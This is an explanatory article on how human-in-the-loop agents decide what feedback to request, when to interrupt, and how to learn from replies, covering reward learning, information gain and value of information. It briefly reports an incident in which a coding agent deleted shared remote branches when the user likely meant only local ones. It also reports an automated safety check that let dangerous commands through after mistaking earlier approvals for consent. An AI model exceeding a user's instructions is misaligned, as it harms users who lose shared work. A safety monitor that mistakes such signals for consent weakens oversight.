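# Human-in-the-Loop Agents: What Feedback to Request, When to Interrupt, and How to Learn from the Answers

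## The basic loop and its three design choices

A human-in-the-loop agent is an AI system that takes actions while a person is available to answer its questions, approve or correct its actions, or take over. Programmers use such agents to edit code and run commands. Laundromats and warehouses run robot arms with a remote operator on call. Feedback is anything the person supplies about the agent's behaviour, from a one-word answer to ten seconds of steering the arms by hand.

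The designer of a human-in-the-loop agent has to decide what feedback the agent should request, when it should stop to ask, and how the reply should change its later behaviour. No single answer works everywhere. A question can be useful before an irreversible step but a nuisance before a trivial one, and it is pointless if the reply arrives after the agent has acted.

Research on asking people questions and learning from them began well before today's AI models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research system that analysed an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or drafted the appointment. It withdrew its question if the user ignored it for a while, and it kept collecting examples from the user's own scheduling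 to improve its estimates. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Power to the People*, credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction in 2003, with a program that let novices teach an image classifier by brushing over the pixels it had got wrong. Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2008 that people teaching an agent give more praise than blame, and Knox and Stone later showed that this habit leads many learning agents to avoid the goal they are being taught. When Cakmak and colleagues let a robot choose its own questions in 2010, it needed fewer examples, but its teachers found the constant questions annoying and some lost track of what they were teaching.

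### One pass through the loop

Programmers commonly use git, a tool that stores separate lines of work as "branches". Each programmer has local branches on their own machine, while a shared server holds remote branches that colleagues may depend on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local branches.

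With a person in the loop, the agent works on that job until something triggers a request, such as a rule that flags deletions on a shared server or the agent's own uncertainty about what "old" covers. An interface then presents the request, either as the bare command with buttons to allow or refuse it, or as a question in plain words. The person may reply within seconds or hours later. The reply changes what the agent does next, and the system may also store it for future use.

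The second example is Isaac 0, a commercial, stationary laundry-folding robot from the San Francisco startup Weave Robotics. It folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. A remote specialist watches through its head and wrist cameras, sees diagnostic information, takes control for what Weave calls a "5-10 second correction", and then hands control back. In mid-2026, New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* reported that the newer Isaac 1, which also makes beds, may still need the same help.

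Such a takeover is called an intervention, a period when a person replaces or corrects the agent's actions. An intervention is human-gated if the person watching determines when it begins, and robot-gated if the machine does. Human-gated designs work only while someone is watching, which affects staffing.

An agent can use a person's reply in several ways. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, separates information that changes the next action during a task from records that developers later use to update the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It also describes a third option, in which the agent writes something to memory and reuses it later with its parameters unchanged. An instruction like "Only touch my local branches" can be stored in memory as a sentence. The wrist movement that frees a snagged sleeve is much harder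 to write down, so the agent usually has to learn it through training.

### What to ask, when to stop, what to keep

Before running the delete command, the coding agent could show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one command, or it could ask a clarifying question, such as "Local branches only, or the shared ones too?" The approval prompt is quicker to answer but gives the agent less information, because a refusal doesn't show whether the user objects to the pattern, to the server, or to deleting anything at all. What users see also seems to affect how closely they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Part of that gap must come from the material itself, since most single commands are harmless and a plan contains more to disagree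 with.

Choosing when to interrupt includes the option of not interrupting. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, offering a suggestion and acting as options within one decision, so the agent weighs each question against waiting for more information. In Claude Code, the timing of interruptions has changed a good deal. Since August 2026, an AI model has reviewed commands by default on most individual and team plans. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals.

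The agent must also decide what a reply means for its future behaviour. A correction can concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person will accept, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable. Permission needs particular care because an agent can mistake other signals for consent. When Anthropic examined dangerous commands that Claude Code's automated check had let through, it found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but then accepted something that only resembled consent, such as approval of a similar action earlier in the session. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, permissions are kept in a separate record that changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws consent, while ordinary feedback updates only the agent's estimate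 of what the user would like.

### How risk, availability and latency change the design

Risk here means how bad a wrong action would be and how hard it would be to undo. Claude Code lets file reads and searches run freely. It does the same for edits inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review, but it sends shell commands and web requests to the check. By the same logic, an agent could delete a local branch whose work already exists elsewhere and just report it, but should stop before changing anything on the server. Robot tasks differ in the same way. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), one robot model folded laundry and made espresso. A crooked fold wastes some seconds, but the robot can shake the shirt out and start again, so an operator can watch and step in late. Spilled coffee can't be recovered, so there is more reason to stop before the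 pour.

Availability is the chance that a person is free to respond in a given period. Its effect depends on what else the agent has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that, in its model, having other work can make an agent ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer would displace that work. An agent with nothing else to do gains nothing while it waits, so if it has a promising place to look, it should look there first. A coding agent that still has a test suite to run should therefore ask about the branches now and run the tests meanwhile. If the branches are its only job, it should first check the project's notes for a clean-up rule. If nobody is there at all, the agent cannot ask. In its mode for unattended runs, Claude Code ends the process after repeated blocks. A laundry robot without an operator could put the pillowcase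 aside and fold the next shirt.

Latency, the time between a request or an action and the feedback on it, matters much more for the laundry robot than for the agent working on a branch. If that agent waits for an answer before acting, a reply after lunch is as useful as an instant one, apart from the delay, because the branch stays as it is. Cloth can move in the meantime. Gao and colleagues point out that a target position can go out of date while a robot is still computing its movement, and the same is true of an operator's instruction sent over a slow connection. A laundry robot therefore needs either a fast link and someone already watching, or a safe way to hold still until help comes. A comment that arrives ten minutes late is too late to help with the shirt, but it may still be useful as training data.

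### How feedback becomes a better policy

Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule (usually a trained model) that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce actions that a person demonstrated. *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's plain-language account of the same work, explains a well-known difficulty with using this approach for robots. A policy that copies demonstrations makes small errors. Each error leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where a larger error is more likely, and the errors compound until the task fails. Corrections help because they show the right action in situations that the policy itself got into. The DAgger family of methods turns this idea into a training procedure.

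Corrections have limits too. Amin and colleagues note that taking over is disruptive, and that even expert operators vary in quality and cannot improve subtle things such as overall speed. To improve those, the team used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to obtain more reward over time, where reward is a number that scores what happened. Their reward was −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, so a fast success scored best. People judged whether attempts succeeded. Where people cannot look at every attempt, developers can train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score behaviour in their place.

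A score at the end does not show which movement earned it. If the robot grips a coffee-machine handle at a bad angle, the trouble appears only later, when the handle will not go in. A second model, the value function, therefore predicts the total reward still to come from any given moment. The advantage of an action is how much better things turned out than that prediction:

advantage = reward collected over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

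Suppose the value function predicts −1,000 for a half-folded shirt, meaning a thousand more steps, or 20 seconds at this robot's 50 commands a second. Over the next 50 steps the robot lays a sleeve flat, and the prediction rises to −900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the movement saved about a second. Had the sleeve slipped and the prediction dropped to −1,100, the advantage would have been −150. (The figures are illustrative.)

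### Rescuing the task and improving the policy

A single intervention can both correct the current task and provide training data. The warehouse-robot company Ultra, writing in Physical Intelligence (2026), describes remote operators who step in so that a customer's order goes out correctly, and the recordings are used to train the next version of the model. These two purposes are easy to confuse because one intervention so often serves both.

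A correction can help train the policy without rescuing a task, or rescue a task without being a good example to train on. For *ClothDojo (2026)*, a garment-folding project in simulation, researchers ran the policy 800 times on each task. A person then picked out runs in which it had looped or made a mess of the cloth, restored the simulation to a chosen moment, and demonstrated what to do from there. There was no task to rescue, so the person's availability and latency hardly mattered. The opposite case is an operator who yanks a sleeve straight to finish a customer's load on time. The training method of Amin and colleagues labels every human correction as a good action, on the assumption that experts always correct well, so it would train the policy to copy the operator's hasty motion.

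Questions likewise differ in whether their answers help with the current task or with later ones. The answer to "Is Maria still using this branch?" may settle today's clean-up but have no value next month. The answer to "Which of these two finished piles is neater?" improves neither pile, but it is the kind of judgment used to train a reward model. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference for an agent that books travel and does other online chores. Suppose that asking for a user's seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 for effort and privacy, and that knowing it improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because asking would mean a net loss of 0.10. Over four bookings, however, the answer would add 0.20, which is more than the penalty. In the paper's benchmark of artificial user profiles,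 about a third of the preferences worth acquiring over 20 tasks were of this kind. The method that considered only the current task acquired 5.1% of them, while the one that counted future use acquired 80.3%. In the same tests, asking about everything left users worse off than asking nothing.

The most informative question is also not always the best one for the task. *CLEAT* (2026) values a question by how much better the current policy performs with the answer than it would by continuing without asking. In one of its examples, two policies receive the same information, but the answer is worth one half to the first and zero to the second. Training also changes these values, so a question that was once worth asking may later waste the user's time.

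The timing of feedback also matters. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that asks before acting when its memory holds no relevant preference, and updates that memory when the user corrects it afterwards. In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate for her favourite drink, learns that it is Coke, and later brings her a Coke when she is sleepy and would rather have tea. The agent had no reason to ask again because it already had a stored preference, but Kate's correction can help it choose tea the next time she is sleepy.

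Their analysis shows how much each channel reduces errors. Over *T* tasks, of which a fraction *γ* are ambiguous, an agent that never asks beforehand makes errors in proportion to *γT*. Asking *k* questions on each ambiguous task, each splitting the possibilities evenly among *m* answers, cuts those errors by a factor of *m*<sup>*k*</sup>, so two good yes-or-no questions remove about three quarters of them. If the user's preferences change *K* times, an agent that ignores corrections can make mistakes in proportion to *T*, while one that updates after the first error following each change makes roughly *K*. The second result assumes that the correction reveals the right action and that the user speaks up at that first error, since the agent learns nothing if the user drinks the Coke without comment.

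## Kinds of feedback and what each one tells the learner

Kinds of feedback differ in how many alternatives a reply rules out, and in how much time, skill and attention a person needs to give it. When Kate turns down the Coke and asks for tea, the agent learns that the Coke was wrong and that tea would have been right. If she had only given a thumbs-down, the agent would have learned just that the Coke was wrong.

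### Demonstrations, corrections and edits

In a demonstration, a person does the whole task while the system records each observation and the action that followed. A person can guide a robot arm by hand, steer it with a joystick or control it with gestures. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares these three methods. It notes that researchers often treat hand-guiding as the most natural, but cites earlier work in which a gamepad improved some measures of quality, though it took longer. The person has to be able to do the task through the robot's body, and the demonstration is usually slow, so a robot that only copies it will be slow too. In a user study for *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), participants generally needed more than 5 seconds to show a pick-and-place motion, and the quickest took 3.9. After they had corrected the robot's own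 attempts, the robot averaged 3.4 seconds.

In a correction, the person watches the agent's attempt and changes part of it, and the system records both the original motion and the altered one. A push on the arm happens at a single moment, so the software has to work out what it implies for the rest of the path. One common method bends the whole path smoothly through the new point and keeps both ends in place. Correcting takes less work than demonstrating the whole motion, but the person must spot the fault in time, and a push meant to raise the arm can also slow it down. Some participants in the pick-and-place study therefore corrected the path first and the speed afterwards. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving something in the scene instead of the robot, so a person might slide a vase out of the arm's way.

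In software, editing the output is much the same thing. The user of a coding agent rewrites a few lines of a proposed change, and the system stores both versions. The user needs enough skill to do that part of the work. People also tend to fix only what bothers them, so an unchanged line may be one they liked or one they never read.

### Comparisons, ratings and approvals

In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one or, in some systems, calls them about equal. The system records the pair and the answer. A person can say which of two folded shirts looks neater without knowing how to fold one, but they have to see a difference. In a test for *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they stated a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time even on similar pairs, and always right once the difference was large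 enough.

A person giving a numerical rating watches only one behaviour at a time but has to keep a scale in mind and apply it consistently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the eight participants often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar scores in the task, but agents trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), another eight people judged how well captions fitted images, taking about ten seconds each time. They were slightly faster when choosing between two options than when giving a number, despite the extra reading, and they agreed with each other more.

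A person approves or refuses a proposed action or a finished attempt with one press of a button, which records a yes or a no for that behaviour. This takes the least effort of any kind of feedback, so it is also easy to do without looking. People also lean towards praise and judge relative to what they expected. Someone used to a clumsy robot may give a fold a thumbs-up, then may give the same fold a thumbs-down a month later because they have come to expect more.

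### Comments, answers and the stop button

With a free-text comment such as "the sleeves are inside out", a person can name the fault, which they can't do by pressing a button. They need no skill with the controls, but putting the complaint into words takes time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged a hundred items in each of two datasets, taking just under a minute per judgment and roughly another five to explain it aloud afterwards. Marking phrases is a quicker way to show what is wrong. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who marked the passages they liked and disliked in two long responses spent 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for just choosing the better response. Most of the time evidently went on reading. The main danger with comments is that the agent may misinterpret them. For example, a robot told not to go into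 the water could obey by never moving, even though someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

When the agent asks a question, it sets the terms of the feedback. The system stores the question with the reply, and a clear question can take a second to answer. The agent causes many of the errors in this kind of feedback. If it asks "local branches or shared ones?" and the user wants to keep everything from the last month, wherever it is stored, either answer will be misleading.

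Pressing stop takes little skill, but the person has to watch the agent closely. The system records when the person pressed stop and what led up to it. Some people press late and others at the first sign of trouble. Either way, the agent learns that continuing looked worse to the person than stopping, but not what it should have done instead.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula to cover nearly all of these. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice: the person did one thing out of a set of things they could have done, and tended to choose what fits the reward they have in mind. The probability of choosing option *c* from the set *C* is

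P(*c*) = exp(*β* × reward of *c*) / sum of exp(*β* × reward of *c′*) over every option *c′* in *C*

The number *β* describes how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and when *β* is large the person almost always picks that option.

Because rewards score only the robot's behaviour, the model also needs a "grounding", a rule that translates each option open to the person, such as pressing a button, into something the robot might do. Pressing a stop button stands for what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, while not pressing it stands for the rest of the robot's planned motion. A thumbs-down means the robot's attempt was worse than what the person had expected. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, which nobody lists explicitly.

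A comparison is the simplest case, since the set holds just two behaviours, A and B, and each stands for itself. Writing *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> for their rewards, the formula becomes exp(*βr*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*βr*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*βr*<sub>B</sub>)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*βr*<sub>A</sub>) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

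This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which most systems that learn from comparisons still use. If shirt A has a reward of 3, shirt B has a reward of 2 and *β* is 1, people choose A 73% of the time. If *β* is 3, they choose it 95% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both shirts are good or both are terrible.

The learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the reward from the user's choice. Suppose a user cares about either neatness or speed, with equal probability. A is better by 2 if the user cares about neatness, and B is better by 1 if the user cares about speed. With *β* = 1, a neatness user picks A 88% of the time and a speed user 27%. When the user picks A, the probability of neatness rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second, similar answer raises it to 91%. The learner combines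 different kinds of feedback in the same way, multiplying the probabilities and using a separate *β* for each kind. This assumes that each reply depends only on the reward and not on earlier replies.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options a person chose from is implicit, the learner may get it wrong and infer a worse reward. For example, a robot that assumes the slow demonstrators above could have moved at any speed will conclude that they like slow motion, when in fact they couldn't go faster.

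Stops can also have a formula of their own. In the one that Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use, the person's patience wears out as mistakes add up:

P(stop now) = 1 − exp(−*λ* × accumulated shortfall)

The shortfall is how much worse the agent's actions have been than the best available ones, with older mistakes counting for less, and *λ* measures how unforgiving the person is. With *λ* at 0.1, a shortfall of 2 gives an 18% chance of a stop at that step, and a shortfall of 10 gives 63%. Under this model, the steps where the person did not press the button are also evidence.

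### How much an answer can convey, and at what price

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the learner can get from a reply. The ceiling is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable it is before it arrives:

*H* = −(sum of *p* × log<sub>2</sub> *p* over the possible answers)

The information in an answer is measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit, and only if both answers were equally likely. A choice among *k* options conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so a choice among four conveys at most 2. Predictable answers convey much less. Claude Code users approve 97% of single commands, so the average answer conveys at most 0.19 bits. They reject 39% of plans, so the average answer about a plan conveys at most 0.96 bits, about five times as much. In both cases, an agent learns less than the maximum if it can partly predict which requests users will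 refuse.

Richer answers take longer to give, so bits per second is a fairer measure. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed online participants answering questions about whether words have positive or negative connotations, with 83 people using one question format and 63 using another. They then simulated how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75% accuracy, drawing the simulated answers from human data. The table combines their figures, and its last column multiplies the number of answers by the time per answer.

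| What the person does | Ceiling per answer | Measured time | Ceiling per second | Answers to reach 75% | Implied total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 0.23 bits | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Picks the most positive or most negative of four words and labels it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 0.46 bits | 468 | 51 min |
| Ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 0.40 bits | 191 | 55 min |

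Ranking needs the fewest answers by far but saves no time over picking one word, at least with four words on the screen. For picking, the best list length was three, because longer lists took more time than the extra information was worth. Ranking kept improving up to ten words, the longest list considered. These results depend on the interface. With a different set of response times, the best question was a choice between two words.

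For robots, the times are often guesses. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that chooses which kind of feedback to request by weighing its expected information against the effort it takes. The paper assumes effort values of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgment. An earlier experiment with people casts doubt on that order, though the numbers are plausible. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons gave 144 online participants either a simulated moon-landing task or an image-captioning task. Each participant tried demonstrating, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two examples, and marking the best part of one example.

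In the landing task, choosing between two videos took longer than flying the lander, and people were less confident in their choices than in their flying. Marking the best part was the slowest and most frustrating kind of feedback in both tasks, which is a concern for anyone planning to ask users which moment of a robot's attempt was good. But flying took more attention than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since participants reacted more slowly to a side task while flying. The lander also had only four controls, and demonstration would probably have done much worse with a two-armed robot.

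### Experiments that compare and combine kinds

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, and it used simulated feedback rather than human feedback. It tested six kinds: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (each a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions), and comparisons between descriptions. The ten simulated tasks were six in which a jointed body learns to move, three in highway driving and one with a robot arm. A program generated 10,000 items of each kind, using the task's true reward or agents that already did the task well. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then trained a new agent on each reward model.

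Comparisons are the standard choice, but other kinds of feedback matched or beat them across the tasks. Descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than descriptions did. Small errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections, perhaps because they kept the reward model from fitting too closely to pairs that were almost the same. The results for descriptions are less convincing than they look, however, because the program could read the average reward of a group straight from the task, and it's hard to imagine a person scoring thousands of clusters of joint angles. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect in practice.

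The results also show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. In one walking task the model agreed closely with the true reward but the agent still did badly, while in another the agreement was low and the agent came close to expert level. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind in one running task, but no better than a typical single kind in another.

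Baur and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, infer a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, rather than averaging separate models. Their method uses a different probability formula for each kind of feedback. On small grid worlds, each kind left different gaps. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated path and little else. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the places to avoid. Comparisons covered more of the grid but led the method to overrate squares that the agent merely passed through often.

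Scores in these tests are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. On a grid with a cliff, the joint method scored 100 and averaging scored 54.9. Using more kinds of feedback did not always help. In a moon-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four kinds together scored 93.5. In the main tests, combinations had more feedback in total than single kinds did. When the team fixed the total number of items, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often did better.

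The most practical result comes from a test in which the researchers made the simulated person less reliable than the formulas assumed, one kind of feedback at a time. On two of the grids, bad comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the joint method's score by at most 10%, because the other kinds compensated. Bad demonstrations cut it to between 38% and 50%. Real demonstrations have systematic faults, such as slowness, so a team that mixes kinds of feedback should check its demonstrations first. The feedback was again simulated, so these percentages may not hold for people.

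*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with an unlimited supply of error-free answers, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. This is because a person can compare any two behaviours, including ones that start from different situations, while a demonstration beats only the alternatives from its own starting point. With a small supply of answers the order reverses, because one comparison rules out a single alternative while one demonstration implicitly rules out a great many. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best thing to request early on, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. The learner that Fitzgerald and colleagues built arrived at much the same pattern by itself. In three of its four tasks it asked for one demonstration and then mostly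 comparisons, until the assumed costs pushed it towards yes-or-no questions.

Tests with real people are smaller. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in pairs and 21 minutes using a tool for comparing whole groups. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, although the experts found comparing pairs easier.

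### Choosing which examples to show

If the designer chooses comparisons, the learner still has to pick which pairs to show. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer the learner can predict least well, but this can produce questions that are too hard for the user to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would in principle eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

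Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the learner already knew the user's preferences

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the reply, and the second is high when the user would be unsure of it. Suppose the user's ideal speed is either 3 or 7 metres per second, with equal probability, and the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from it. The first term is 1 bit whether the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 or between 2 and 8. But with *β* = 1, a user whose ideal is 3 prefers 4.9 to 5.1 only 55% of the time, so the gain is about 0.007 bits. The same user prefers 2 to 8 with 98% probability, so the gain is 0.87 bits. Both questions divide the range at 5, but the second is more than a hundred times as informative because the user can answer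 it reliably.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a pair of identical options is an optimal question under the popular method they wanted to replace, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. That method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other question first. With information gain, the robot learned faster in simulation, and people who taught a real robot found its questions easier. Later methods also look for pairs that people can tell apart. *CLARIFY* (2025) learns which pairs are ambiguous and avoids them, and *SENIOR* (2025) favours clips with visibly different motion. Ease isn't enough, since the first term of the information gain is near zero when the robot can already predict the answer.

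The learner can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together, because people differ in reliability and the same question can be more useful to ask one person than another.

There is good evidence that selecting questions carefully saves effort when a learner starts from nothing. In the word experiment, choosing the words actively cut the number of four-word rankings needed from 315 to 196. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) likewise reports that pairing items by expected information took substantially fewer annotations than pairing them at random. The evidence is weaker for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit over random choice when training models on preferences between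 their own fresh answers. It attributes this to how much these models already know from earlier training, and to their answers varying enough for a random pair to be useful. The study tried only one selection strategy, used AI judges and did not cover the largest models, so a better strategy might still help. A robot learning one household's habits starts with far less knowledge and can get far fewer answers, so careful selection is more likely to be worth the effort.

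## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

A question can be informative and still not be worth asking. Information gain, which the previous section used to choose comparisons, doesn't account for what the agent would do with the answer or how bad a mistake would be. Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966 developed the value of information, a measure that includes both.

To use it, the agent needs a belief, meaning a probability *b*(*θ*) for each thing *θ* that the user might want. It also needs a utility *U*(*θ*, *a*), a number for how good action *a* would be if the user wanted *θ*. The best result it can expect without asking is

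*V*(*b*) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of the sum of *b*(*θ*) × *U*(*θ*, *a*)

The agent then goes through the possible answers to a question. For each answer *y*, it works out what it would believe after hearing it and how well its best action would do under that new belief. The value of the question is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus what the agent could expect anyway:

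value of information = sum over answers *y* of *P*(*y*) × *V*(belief after *y*) − *V*(*b*)

The agent asks if the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the burden of asking. Otherwise it takes the best action given its current beliefs, which may be to do nothing.

An answer is worth something only if it could change the agent's action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an answer can't be worth less than zero before the cost of asking is subtracted. If the agent updates its belief correctly, its possible new beliefs average out to the old one. It would therefore expect exactly *V*(*b*) if it ignored the answer, and being free to switch actions can't lower that expected value.

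### The same confidence with different stakes

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete an old branch, and two branches fit the description. The agent is 90% sure which one the user means. Deleting the right branch has a utility of 10, doing nothing has a utility of 0, and asking a question subtracts 2. Deleting the wrong branch has a utility of -5 if the agent can restore it with some trouble, and -200 if no other copy exists.

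| | Mistake costs 5 | Mistake costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the likelier branch | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Best result without asking | 8.5 | 0 |
| Best result after an answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the answer | 1.5 | 10 |
| Value minus the cost of asking | −0.5 | 8 |
| Decision | Act | Ask |

The agent is equally confident in both cases, but it should act in one and ask in the other. With these numbers, asking is better once the loss from a mistake exceeds 10. The answer is never worth more than 10, however large that loss is, because the agent can always leave both branches alone.

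By the same arithmetic, if the penalty for a mistake is *m*, the agent needs a confidence of (8 + *m*) / (10 + *m*) before it acts, which is about 87% when *m* is 5 and just over 99% when *m* is 200.

The values in the table are for a user who always answers correctly. If the user names the wrong branch 5% of the time, the answer is worth 0.75 in the first case and 7.55 in the second. In the second case, the agent should delete the branch it suspected if the user confirms it, but delete nothing if the user names the other one, because it would then be only 68% sure that the user named the right branch.

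An agent can also find out what the user wants by acting. Suppose a mistake subtracts 15 from the payoff. If the action is final, deleting the likelier branch is worth 7.5 and asking is worth 8, so the agent should ask. If the user will notice the mistake and the agent can then delete the right branch, acting is worth 8.5 and the agent should go ahead, because it still gains the 10 after a mistake.

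### Running the calculation with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into an algorithm in which a language model supplies the beliefs and imagines the answers. It goes as follows:

1. Start a history containing the user's instruction, and have the model give a probability to each possible intent.
2. Have the model write a few candidate questions, each with a fixed list of answers.
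3. Compute the best expected utility of acting now.
4. For each question, have the model predict the user's reply under each possible intent. Weight these predictions by the current belief to get the probability of each reply.
5. Add each imagined reply to the history, have the model estimate the belief again, and compute the best expected utility under it. Average over the replies.
6. Subtract the present best expected utility and the cost of the question.
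7. Pick the question with the highest result. If that result is zero or less, stop asking.
8. Otherwise ask it, add the real reply to the history, update the belief and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of questions.
9. Take the action with the highest expected utility.

The team tested this in four domains. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. In medical diagnosis, it had to pick one of 15 diseases using histories from real doctor-patient chats, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer. In a flight task, it saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request and scored how well the agent's purchase matched the original request.

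They compared the algorithm with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it has enough information, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. The table gives GPT-4.1's combined results for the first two domains. Each score is the total reward from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the cost of the questions.

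| Policy | Animals right | Questions per animal | Diagnoses right | Questions per diagnosis | Score, 0.01 a question | Score, 0.05 a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to stop | 68% | 17.8 | 53% | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Always 10 questions | 60% | 10 | 78% | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always 20 (10 for a diagnosis) | 87% | 20 | 78% | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
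| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Value of information | 76% | 11.8 | 78% | 8.1 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

(The accuracies and question counts in the last row come from the run at the lower cost. The other run was nearly the same.)

Dong and colleagues emphasise that their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. They report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. "Matched" is generous in places, since always asking 20 questions scored 14.40 in this setting. The extra eight or so questions per animal added a penalty of 0.08 but raised the chance of a correct guess by 0.11, so the algorithm had stopped slightly too early. Its advantage is that nobody had to choose the number of questions in advance. When the penalty per question rose to 0.05, the 20-question policy fell to 6.00 and the algorithm outscored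 every other method in the table.

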